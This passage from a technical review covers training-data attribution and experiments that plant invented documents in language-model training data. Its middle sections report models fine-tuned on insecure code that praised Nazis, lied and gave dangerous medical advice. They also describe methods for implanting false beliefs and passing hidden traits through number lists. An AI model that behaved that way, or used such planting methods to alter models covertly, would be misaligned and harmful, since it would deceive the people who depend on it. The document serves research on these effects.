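The noise is much larger relative to the effect when only one example is removed. Suppose that each of 50,000 training images changes an output by about the same amount, half of them upwards and half downwards. The outputs of models trained on random halves of the data would then have a standard deviation of about 112 times the effect of one image. If $\lambda$ is 3.43, the standard deviation between seeds would be about 207 times that effect. To detect the effect of removing one image at two standard errors, an experimenter would need about 340,000 runs with the image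 and as many without it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed the same problem in a small network trained on data about concrete. They predicted how removing each training example would change the network's outputs, then retrained without it to check. With few seeds, the correlation between the predicted and measured changes was close to zero, because the outputs varied so much from seed to seed. The correlation rose as they averaged over more seeds, even though the runs with and without an example had unrelated seeds. So the effects were real but too small to detect in a handful of runs.

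Pairing the runs reduces the number needed, provided that removing an example doesn't disturb the rest of training. *LoRIF* removed the example from its original batch, leaving seven examples instead of eight, and kept every later batch the same. Moving the following examples forward to fill the gap would have changed all the later batches too.

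## Adding invented documents to the training data

Removing documents works only as well as the search that finds them. Models still answered many questions about Paris and France after experimenters replaced the training documents that mentioned both. Adding documents about an invented fact avoids this problem because they are the model's only source for it. Anything the model knows about the fact beyond lucky guessing must come from them, and its answers before the addition show how often it guesses correctly.

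This advantage lasts only until the invented fact reaches the web, where later models may train on it. It is also weaker for behaviours than for facts. Ordinary text already contains plenty of flattery and concern for animals, so a model can learn either without any planted documents. Experiments on behaviour therefore need a good comparison model.

### Designing the experiment

A typical experiment has seven steps:

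1. State which data should change which behaviour, and compared with what. "Documents about animal welfare make a model more compassionate" is incomplete until the experimenter says what the other model will train on.
2. Write the documents. A language model usually does this. For *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), one wrote news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary that all took a false fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a test that started from poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with each other and state the fact directly helped much more than making them look realistic.
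3. Write control documents in the same way about something else. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared documents about animal welfare with documents about urban density. On their 26-question test of concern for animals, the two models scored 55.7 and 44.8 per cent. A control is necessary because scores can rise for unrelated reasons. General training in following instructions raised one base model's score from 10.2 per cent to between 17 and 20.
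4. Choose the dose, preferably more than one. The experimenters behind *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used 10,000 documents for each false fact in their main comparison models and trained on each document once.
5. Choose the training stage. Adding documents to a finished model takes little computation, while adding them to pretraining is closer to how a model meets most of its text.
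6. Test the model in wording that the documents don't contain, so that reciting a sentence doesn't count as knowing the fact. Some experiments go further and ask for a fact in the opposite direction from the one in the documents.
7. Repeat the experiment with several seeds. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same template to three language models, and training on the resulting documents led to scores of 46.7, 38.4 and 37.3 per cent. They trained only one model on each set, so the differences could come from the writing or from chance in training.

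### A thousand documents in two corpora

The size of a dose depends on what surrounds it. Suppose an experimenter writes a thousand documents of 500 tokens each and mixes them evenly into other text:

| | Fine-tuning set | Pretraining corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 10 million | 500 billion |
| Planted tokens | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Planted share | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Average distance from one planted document to the next | 10,000 tokens | 500 million tokens |

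The share of invented documents is 50,000 times higher in the fine-tuning set than in the pretraining corpus. The experimenter would need 50 million invented documents to reach 5 per cent of the pretraining corpus.

But the model sees a thousand planted documents in both cases, and their share of the training data doesn't show how many training steps apart they are. In a pretraining run with 2.1 million tokens per step, a planted document would come up about once every 240 steps. In a fine-tuning run with 32,000 tokens per step, about three would come up at every step. If the model forgets quickly, the effect of one planted document may fade before the next one appears.

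### Invented facts during pretraining

Hoyeon Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this forgetting in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (They are a different team from the Chang and colleagues who developed TrackStar.) They resumed pretraining from saved checkpoints of OLMo models with one and seven billion weights, and replaced part of some batches with passages about invented subjects, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. The model saw a passage once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words. Repeats came 100 steps apart, and ordinary pretraining then continued.

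Each passage had fifteen test sentences that ended in a phrase for the model to predict. Five were copied from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine facts from several sentences. The probability of the right phrase jumped after each exposure to the passage and then fell. The jump was largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that combined facts.

Hoyeon Chang and colleagues describe the fall with a simple formula. Let $R(t)$ be the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak. Then

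$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where $a$ measures the speed of forgetting. The model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Repeating a passage in the same words produced larger jumps than paraphrasing it, but the model also forgot faster, and after 2,000 steps the gains were about the same.

If a fact comes up again before the last gain has disappeared, the gains accumulate. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns a fact whose appearances are too far apart, however long training lasts. If so, the spacing of the thousand planted documents would matter at least as much as their share of the corpus. With batches one-sixteenth the size, each exposure had a larger immediate effect that faded sooner, so a planted fact would have to come up more often when training uses small batches.

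### Ten experiments in one training run

Pretraining a separate model for every question is expensive, so Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run. They trained a version of the one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, 3.7 billion of which (1.8 per cent) belonged to the experiments. They compared it with the original OLMo 2 model at a matching point in its training. They also trained models of three other sizes, from 179 million to 2.7 billion weights.

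One experiment varied how often invented facts appeared in the training data, aiming for a target instead of using the usual fixed amount. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they would appear in the next stretch of training. By the end, the model answered 25 per cent of questions about these facts correctly. The added text totalled 26 million tokens, or 0.012 per cent of the training text. Another experiment added benchmark questions with their answers. The model's accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point on questions added 4 times and by 19 points on questions added 144 times.

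The ten experiments could have interfered with each other. Let $Y_i^S$ be the result of experiment $i$ when the training data includes the set of experiments $S$. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if, for every set $T$ of the others,

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

where the symbol in the middle means "has the same distribution as". Ten experiments have 1,024 possible combinations, so checking this directly would require far more training than running them separately. They approximated the check with short runs instead. Starting from an existing checkpoint, they trained for a few steps with about 1 per cent of the text taken from a single experiment, then measured the results of all ten. They did this for each experiment and once for all of them together.

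The test detected interference between standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to an easy science benchmark raised accuracy on the harder version by 6.2 points. The test found no significant effect of any of the ten experiments on another, but it can miss interactions that build up slowly over 100,000 steps, and it was unsuitable for one of the ten, an experiment on memorising text. It is more reassuring that five of the experiments in the main run reproduced findings that other researchers had obtained in separate runs.

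### Insecure code and its controls

Some planted data affects behaviour unrelated to its subject. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, from earlier work by Betley and other colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

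Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it behaved normally, so training on code in general was not responsible. The other had the same insecure replies, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on it also seemed normal, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause misalignment. The original team suggested that models became misaligned when the code implied malicious intent.

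Dubiński and colleagues later found that training on the second control could also produce misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on it with seven seeds and confirmed that the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when they worded the same questions like the training requests, with phrases such as "I'm preparing materials for my class", 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests. The stated purpose had restricted the misaligned behaviour to certain contexts in GPT-4.1. The reworded questions had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3 per cent of the time.

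The format of the training data affects misalignment, as does its content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, for example by turning a false rule about blood donation into a function, and rewrote insecure code as advice. The advice versions produced more misalignment than the code versions, and changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average. They also found that a fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts that the original model had represented as similar to the training data. This fits the finding that the wording of test questions can bring out misalignment.

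The effect also varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For twelve datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless replies, and the controls stayed close to zero. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training data, and scored each by

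$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behaviour. A model that went from 20 to 60 per cent would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The first figure may be too high, because fine-tuning also made Ministral less capable, and a wrong answer can look like a dishonest one. The second may reflect the training method, which left some parts of Qwen's unusual architecture unchanged. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each combination, so they can't tell how much a repeat would change the scores.

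They also asked the models the eight questions from the original study. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to these questions, but it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the broader test. With only the original questions, they would have concluded that the insecure code had no effect on these models.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, the training data has no visible connection to the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest, without the instruction about cats. The student often becomes more likely to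 say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

In the classic form of the experiment, the teacher and the student start from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the teacher has weights $\theta + \delta$, where $\theta$ are the student's weights and the small change $\delta$ is what makes the teacher love cats. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the number prompts with respect to its weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by $J\delta$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

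$$\delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves in the direction of the change that made the teacher favour cats, or at worst perpendicular to it, even though the prompts are only about numbers. The argument fails for a model with unrelated starting weights, because the same $\delta$ would have no particular connection to cats. The argument also covers only a single step and assumes that the teacher's weights were altered, whereas the teacher in the standard experiment is only given an extra instruction.

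The published evidence is consistent with this condition. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that, "unlike classical subliminal learning", traits can pass between different models if a teacher selects which existing examples the student trains on. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) studied five open models but always used the same checkpoint for teacher and student, so they didn't test the condition.

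Subliminal learning can fail even when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them, whose complexity is limited by a setting called the rank. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the text that introduces the assistant before a conversation. At rank 32, students trained with the default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of the training settings. This conclusion is best supported for open models, because the strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning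 service, which doesn't disclose its method.

An experiment that measures only the trait under study can miss larger changes in other traits. Zhao and Zhong used 30 traits of each kind, such as 30 colours, and measured how training on each teacher's output changed the student's probability of naming each one. In 75.3 per cent of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, training on the output of a teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

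Searching for similar words or meanings could not connect a list of numbers to a love of cats. A controlled experiment can reveal the connection, because the teacher's instruction is the only planned difference between the two sets of number lists. A gradient-based search might also detect it, since the overlap in the calculation above is a sum of gradient products like those in TracIn. But the effect would be spread over thousands of lists, each with a tiny score.

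### Documents or conversations

Experimenters can present the same idea in documents or in sample conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the two methods using the assistant model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as normal good practice and linked it to helpful AI systems. They trained another on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs in which an AI gave compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. The table shows each copy's percentage score on the animal-welfare test.

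| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents had a much larger effect at first, but their format may not be the reason. With the question-and-answer pairs, the model trained only on the replies, which averaged 74 tokens. It learned from about 0.19 million relevant tokens, compared with 5.12 million for the documents, a 27-fold difference. The content also differed, because the documents made claims about what AI systems are like while the pairs demonstrated how to answer. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge these differences and describe the result as a comparison of two whole training procedures. To isolate the effect of format, they would have to put the same content into both formats and train on equal numbers of tokens.

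Brazilek and Tidmarsh's conclusion that document training was more robust to later training is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, where the advantage has disappeared. The document-trained model's score fell during the later training, while the score of the model trained on pairs rose by 11 points, although that training had nothing to do with animals. They suspect that the rise comes from differences in structure between the two sets of conversations. If so, part of the initial gap may reflect how well each model answered the test questions rather than how much weight it gave to animal welfare.

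### From what data can do to what it did

Suppose a deployed assistant gives hostile answers, and someone blames insecure code in its training data. The experiments with GPT-4o show that training on insecure code can have this effect. To conclude that it did here, an investigator would also have to show that the assistant was trained on a similar amount of such code at a similar stage, and that it would have behaved differently without it.

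An experiment's conclusion may not hold when the added data makes up a different share of the training data. In the original experiment, all the fine-tuning data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions, using at least three seeds for each. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, less than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When the model was told to answer in the form of a piece of code, the rate rose to 25.0 per cent for that mixture, and was 22.3 per cent for a mixture with only a fifth insecure code. A small share of insecure code could therefore plausibly explain hostility that appears only in programming tasks, but it is a poor explanation for hostility in everyday conversation.

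Varying the amount of invented text in this way is the best reply to the objection, and experiments like those of Bordt and Pawelczyk do so at the small shares found in pretraining. But such experiments usually start from a corpus without the planted idea, whereas a real corpus may already contain many documents that teach something similar. Adding or removing a few documents would then change little, as with the fact in twenty documents.

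The planted text is also unnaturally uniform. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, including invented documents, harmful advice and number lists. They compared each model's internal activity with that of the original model while both processed the first few words of unrelated web pages. An AI agent that was given the differences and could ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could ask up to fifty questions but was not given the differences identified it for 39 per cent. Minder and colleagues think the traces appear because all the training documents share one subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the input. They found few or no such traces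 after ordinary, varied chat training.

Mixing in ordinary text makes the experiment more realistic. In tests, adding even one ordinary document for every ten planted ones weakened the traces considerably. In the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2, the traces fell to the level of an unmodified model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Some of the apparent success in teaching models false facts may therefore depend on leaving out ordinary text.

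The stage at which documents are added raises a similar problem, because later training can erase their effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that later training removed their documents' advantage, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* (2025) reported lasting effects from documents about AI. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the disagreement, since they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. The most convincing test would be to mix the documents into full pretraining and then apply the developer's usual post-training.

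Results from small models don't transfer simply to larger ones either. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues found that the larger of their two models gained more from each exposure to a fact. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, planted benchmark answers had more effect on larger models, and only models with at least 546 million weights learned reasoning from planted mathematics problems. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and emergent misalignment. Experimenters can test several sizes and look for a trend, but a trend for one behaviour may not hold for another.

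Finally, an experiment tests only the causes that somebody thought of. Even if documents about animal welfare make a model more compassionate, a deployed assistant's compassion could come from novels, veterinary advice or even lists of numbers. Measuring many behaviours helps researchers find unexpected effects. Emergent misalignment was discovered by accident, according to Li, Dai and colleagues. Unexpected causes are harder to find by experiment, because researchers have to choose the data before training begins. Training on random subsets of a corpus avoids the need to guess a cause, but takes too many runs to be practical for large language models.

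## Testing attribution methods where the answer is known

A corpus search scores every document it covers, so it can find causes that nobody thought of. But in an ordinary corpus nobody knows the true sources of an output, so nobody can tell how many of them a search has missed. Invented documents also help with this problem. If fifty of them are a model's only source for an invented fact, a search that starts from that fact should rank those fifty first.

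A test's result depends on how it defines a true source. Most tests use the documents that state the fact, because these are easy to label. A few tests retrain the model without the top-ranked documents and measure how much worse it does. Some methods do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### Fifty invented functions

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on invented facts and then had each attribution method rank the training documents.

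In one task, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same value for every number. The function's name and its value are both new tokens. A language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, unit tests and cheat sheets. The query is "The output of f(67) is", and no document contains the phrase "the output of" or the number in the query. In the other task, each fact is a rule for sorting objects into two queues. A suitcase might go to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue if it doesn't, however heavy or torn it is. The query asks about a valise with a combination of properties that doesn't occur in the documents.

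The experimenters varied the number of documents per fact, $N$, and measured recall as the share of a query's $N$ true documents that appeared among the top $N$. There were 50 facts, so a random order would score 0.02. These are the results for the functions:

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| TRAK, gradients shortened to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
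| TRAK, gradients shortened to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The task is easy for BM25 because the function's name appears only in the query and the function's own documents. The gradient methods benefit less directly from this, and the two that started well got worse as the number of documents grew. Individual documents about the function often had weaker signals than unrelated documents, whereas in the invented example of one fact in twenty documents, a search could still have ranked all twenty above the rest.

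Both repetition and the number of passes over each document change across the table. The experimenters kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model went through each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only 4 times when there were fifty. TRAK's collapse is also partly a result of compression, as the two TRAK rows show. The TrackStar row tests only part of that method, because the experimenters left out its optimizer correction and the step that reduces the weight of whatever all the queries have in common. That step could matter here because every query has the same wording.

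A harder version included one distractor for each true document, a single line such as "The output of g(12) is v" that has the query's wording and the right answer but is about a different function. TRAK's recall fell to 0.01 or less, and EK-FAC's to between 0.01 and 0.18. BM25's recall was still at least 0.89.

TRAK failed because its formula includes a factor $Q$ that is larger for documents the model predicts badly. The model had nearly memorised the true documents, so their $Q$ was below 0.01, while the distractors had a $Q$ of almost 0.2 and therefore counted about twenty times as much. Models trained without any distractors answered the queries at least as well, so the models' ability did not come from the distractors, even if a distractor may make the model more likely to give that answer after those words.

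### How a document's signal gets lost

A document in the function task has about 240 tokens, and only a few of them give the function's value. The usual methods average the gradient over all the tokens, which weakens the signal from those few.

The loss makes the dilution worse. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, the ordinary loss is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$. The experimenters compared it with the negative log-odds, $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose slope is $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$. From there, both losses depend on the weights in the same way, through $p$, so their gradients differ only by a factor:

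$$\nabla(-\ln p) = (1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Under the ordinary loss, a token that the model predicts with probability 0.5 keeps half of its log-odds gradient, and one predicted at 0.99 keeps 1 per cent. Suppose a document has 100 tokens with log-odds gradients of equal size, and the model predicts the function's value at 0.99 and the other 99 tokens at 0.5. The value then contributes 0.02 per cent of the total under the ordinary loss, compared with 1 per cent when log-odds gradients are used. The model predicts the value so well because it has learned the fact, so a fact can contribute least to the gradients of the documents that taught it most thoroughly.

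The experimenters tried two corrections, using log-odds gradients and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. In one of the hardest settings, with distractors and fifty documents per fact, the plain gradient product had a recall of 0.01 with neither correction, 0.30 with the ten tokens alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone and 1.00 with both. Averaged over all settings, the two together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, with the smallest gain for TrackStar and the largest for the plain gradient product.

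The corrections helped less with the sorting rules. EK-FAC's average recall rose from 0.19 to 0.55, the best result of any gradient method, while BM25 scored 1.00. The rules also worked better with more than ten tokens per document, but someone searching a real corpus would have to choose the number of tokens without knowing the right answers.

The factor $(1-p)$ belongs in the influence formula. If the model already predicts a document almost perfectly, giving that document slightly more weight will hardly change the model, so the formula is right to give it a low score. The corrected methods drop the factor and therefore no longer estimate the reweighting derivative. They come closer to finding the documents that state a fact, but testing whether they also find the documents the model depends on requires retraining.

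### Removing what the search found

The same experimenters did retrain models on an older benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, which has 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank training examples and lists the examples that state each fact. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million weights, and picked 50 facts it had learned during fine-tuning. The lists for these facts contained 11,522 examples, or 0.7 per cent of the training set. For each attribution method, they removed the same number of top-ranked examples, fine-tuned the original model again with several random seeds, and compared the resulting accuracy with that of models fine-tuned on the full training set.

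| Examples removed | Share of the listed examples among them | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All the listed examples | 100% | 9 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Chosen by TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| Chosen by TRAK with log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC with both corrections | 28% | 46 |

Removing every example listed as stating a fact did little harm, while removing a set that contained only about a quarter of them did four or five times as much. So the log-odds correction passes both the retraining test and the labelling test. Nearly all of the benefit came from the change of loss, as keeping only the top ten tokens added 2 points for EK-FAC.

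Removing the examples chosen by the corrected EK-FAC also lowered accuracy on other facts, by 14 points for facts of the same kinds but by no more than 4 points for facts of different kinds. The experimenters conclude that the model learns the general pattern of answers to one type of question from some of the top examples. This effect accounts for perhaps a third of the drop on the 50 facts. The rest of the drop is more specific to those facts, although most of the removed examples were not on the lists.

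Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, found a milder version of the same split in a small model that predicts from tables of data. They generated 5,000 synthetic training tasks and recorded how they made each one, including whether it contained a misleading correlation, or shortcut. Influence functions passed the basic retraining test. Removing the top-ranked 5 per cent of tasks lowered the model's score on 22 real datasets by 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing a random 5 per cent lowered it by 0.002, and removing the bottom-ranked 5 per cent raised it by 0.003.

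Bouadi and colleagues then asked which training tasks affected how the model dealt with shortcuts. TracIn was best at finding tasks labelled as containing one. Such tasks were 1.81 times as common near the top of its ranking as in the whole set, against 1.60 times for influence functions. But among the tasks with shortcuts, removing those ranked highest by influence functions did more damage than removing those ranked highest by TracIn (0.030 more than random removal, against 0.023). That gap of 0.007 is less than twice the standard deviation between random removals in the main experiment (0.004), so the reversal is suggestive at best. They conclude more generally that a record of how data was made doesn't show what the data did to the model.

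### Models trained with and without a pattern

*Under the Influence* studied pretraining instead of fine-tuning, using GPT-2 models trained from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, it trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that showed the property. If only the first model passed a test, the removed sentences had presumably taught it to pass, and a search should find them.

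Four of the properties were grammatical patterns, tested with pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Filtering worked well for most patterns. With the largest corpus, accuracy on words like "anymore", which usually need a negation, fell from 86 to 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

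A search that starts from "The boy hurt himself" may retrieve sentences about boys or injuries, which have nothing to do with the choice of pronoun. The experimenters therefore scored each training sentence $z$ by the difference between its influence on the correct sentence $s^+$ and on the incorrect one $s^-$:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

A sentence that raises the likelihood of both versions equally scores zero, so the score should reflect only influence on the choice between them. This contrast requires a matching wrong answer, which someone investigating an ordinary output may not have. For two of the patterns, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results, but it wasn't enough for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore".

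The experiment compared K-FAC, TrackStar and a plain gradient similarity on a sample of five million sentences. It measured precision, the share of the top ten sentences that had the grammatical pattern being tested. K-FAC was the best of the three on all four patterns. It reached 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars"), up to 51 per cent for questions like "Which girls ran?" and for words like "anymore", and only 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns. BM25, a keyword search, found reflexives perfectly, because the two test sentences differ in one word and it only had to search for "himself".

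The results for facts were weaker. A hit had to mention both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. Precision was at most 35 per cent for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia.

Facts were also harder to remove. For each fact the full model had learned, the experimenters deleted the sentences that mentioned both names, along with sentences that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points on Common Corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia, but these figures are net of gains and losses. The full Common Corpus model had learned about 113 of the 601 facts its corpus supported. The filtered model got 52 of those wrong, but it must have got about 30 others right that the full model had missed. The experimenters think it gained these because deleting sentences about Warsaw,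 for instance, removed a rival answer to questions about other capitals.

Chance may also explain some of the movement. Both models started from the same weights, but each was trained only once, with the data in a different order. Nadkarni and colleagues found that a model can lose correct answers even when training is repeated on identical text. Some of the 52 facts could have been lost this way. For those facts, the deleted sentences were not the source, and a search's failure to find them was not an error.

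### Errors or indirect evidence

Most of the top-ranked sentences for facts and reflexives lacked the property that the experimenters were looking for. In K-FAC's results for reflexives, most of these sentences still contained something relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. In K-FAC's results for facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19 per cent mentioned both. A few mentioned neither name but contained a phrase from the question, such as "capital of".

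There is good reason to treat some of this as real evidence. Misra and Mahowald's models learned a construction partly from related phrases, so grammar can be learned indirectly. According to *Under the Influence*, retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* confirmed this, because removing the most influential sentences that were not direct examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. The test for facts is multiple-choice, with about 32 candidate answers on average, so text that often mentions Paris without mentioning France can make Paris a more likely answer to any question about a city.

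Other results look like artefacts of the method. About 22 per cent of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The experimenters blame the step that scales every gradient to length 1, because in a very short text a single name makes up most of the gradient. A similar effect favoured CATT's one-line distractors. With log-odds and no selection of tokens, the plain gradient product scored 0.05 when averaged over a document's tokens and 0.85 when summed, because averaging favours short texts.

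A relevant feature in a retrieved sentence is weak evidence by itself, because masculine pronouns and the names of capital cities are common in any sample of English. For stronger evidence, the feature has to be more common among the top-ranked sentences than in random text, and removing the sentences that have it has to change the model. So far, the grammatical results appear to be mostly indirect evidence, while the results for facts appear to mix real influence on the model's guesses with artefacts of scaling.

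### Making the words misleading

Two other benchmarks were designed to make word matching harder. In the first, *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the training documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The models learned a consistent set of falsehoods, and the words of a query no longer identified its source documents. With Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 ranked 31 per cent of the true documents in its top 50, and a gradient similarity method ranked 63 per cent. BM25 often did best when Jiao and colleagues used earlier versions of the task without the swapped names.

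Gradients may not be the reason for this result, because comparing the model's internal states on the query and on each document also found 63 per cent, with less computation. On the smaller Pythia-1B, however, the best gradient method found 50 per cent, while comparing internal states found 38 per cent.

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether attribution can find unsafe training examples. They hid fewer than 100 among 10,000 ordinary conversations and scored how well each method ranked them, with 1 meaning that all the unsafe examples came first. Then they added safe look-alikes, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The score of LESS, a gradient method, dropped from 0.63 to 0.37 on Llama 3.1 8B, and that of the comparison of internal states dropped from 0.99 to 0.59. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). Deleting the examples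 ranked highest by either attribution method would have removed many refusals, which teach the model to turn down harmful requests.

No method was best at every task. For choosing good training data, baselines often did as well as gradient methods that took about ten times as much computation.

The second benchmark, FakeWiki, comes from *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026). It has 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, paraphrases of some of them, and "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but omit or alter the facts that answer the questions. The researchers trained nine open models with one to eight billion weights on this text, then asked them questions in five ways, including plainly, inside a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text and indirectly. A search counted as successful if its top ten results included the right article or a valid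 variant.

The best of eleven text and embedding searches, chosen separately for each model and type of question, succeeded 37.3 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 55.7 per cent for plain questions and only 12.0 per cent for indirect ones. The researchers also trained a ranking model on 80 per cent of the articles, using anti-documents as examples of wrong answers. On questions about the remaining articles, it succeeded 52.2 per cent of the time on average, but only 17.7 per cent of the time on indirect questions.

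Li and colleagues did not include BM25 or influence functions, so their FakeWiki results don't show which of those is better. The labels show which article each question came from, but not whether that article changed the model's answer, and Li and colleagues warn against reading a high rank as a causal claim. Their ranker was also trained on thousands of labelled examples, and nobody has such labels for a real pretraining corpus.

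### When shared words are enough

These results look contradictory because BM25 is far ahead on some benchmarks and far behind on others. The last column gives CATT's two corrections where the experimenters tried them.

| Test | Measure | BM25 | Best gradient method | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATT functions, 50 documents each | Recall | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| CATT sorting rules, average | Recall | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
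| Reflexive pronouns | Precision in the top ten | 100% | 30% | – |
| Facts with swapped names, Llama 3.1 8B | Recall in the top 50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | – |
| FTRACE-TREX | Drop in accuracy after removal | 15 points | 30 points | 46 points |

BM25 wins the first three tests because the query shares a distinctive word with its true sources: the name of a function, a property such as "red strap", or "himself". Swapping the names removes this clue. BM25 lost on FTRACE-TREX for a different reason. It found most of the documents that state the facts, but the test measured how much the model depended on the documents. The same explanation fits Chang and colleagues' comparison, in which BM25 found the supporting passages but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more.

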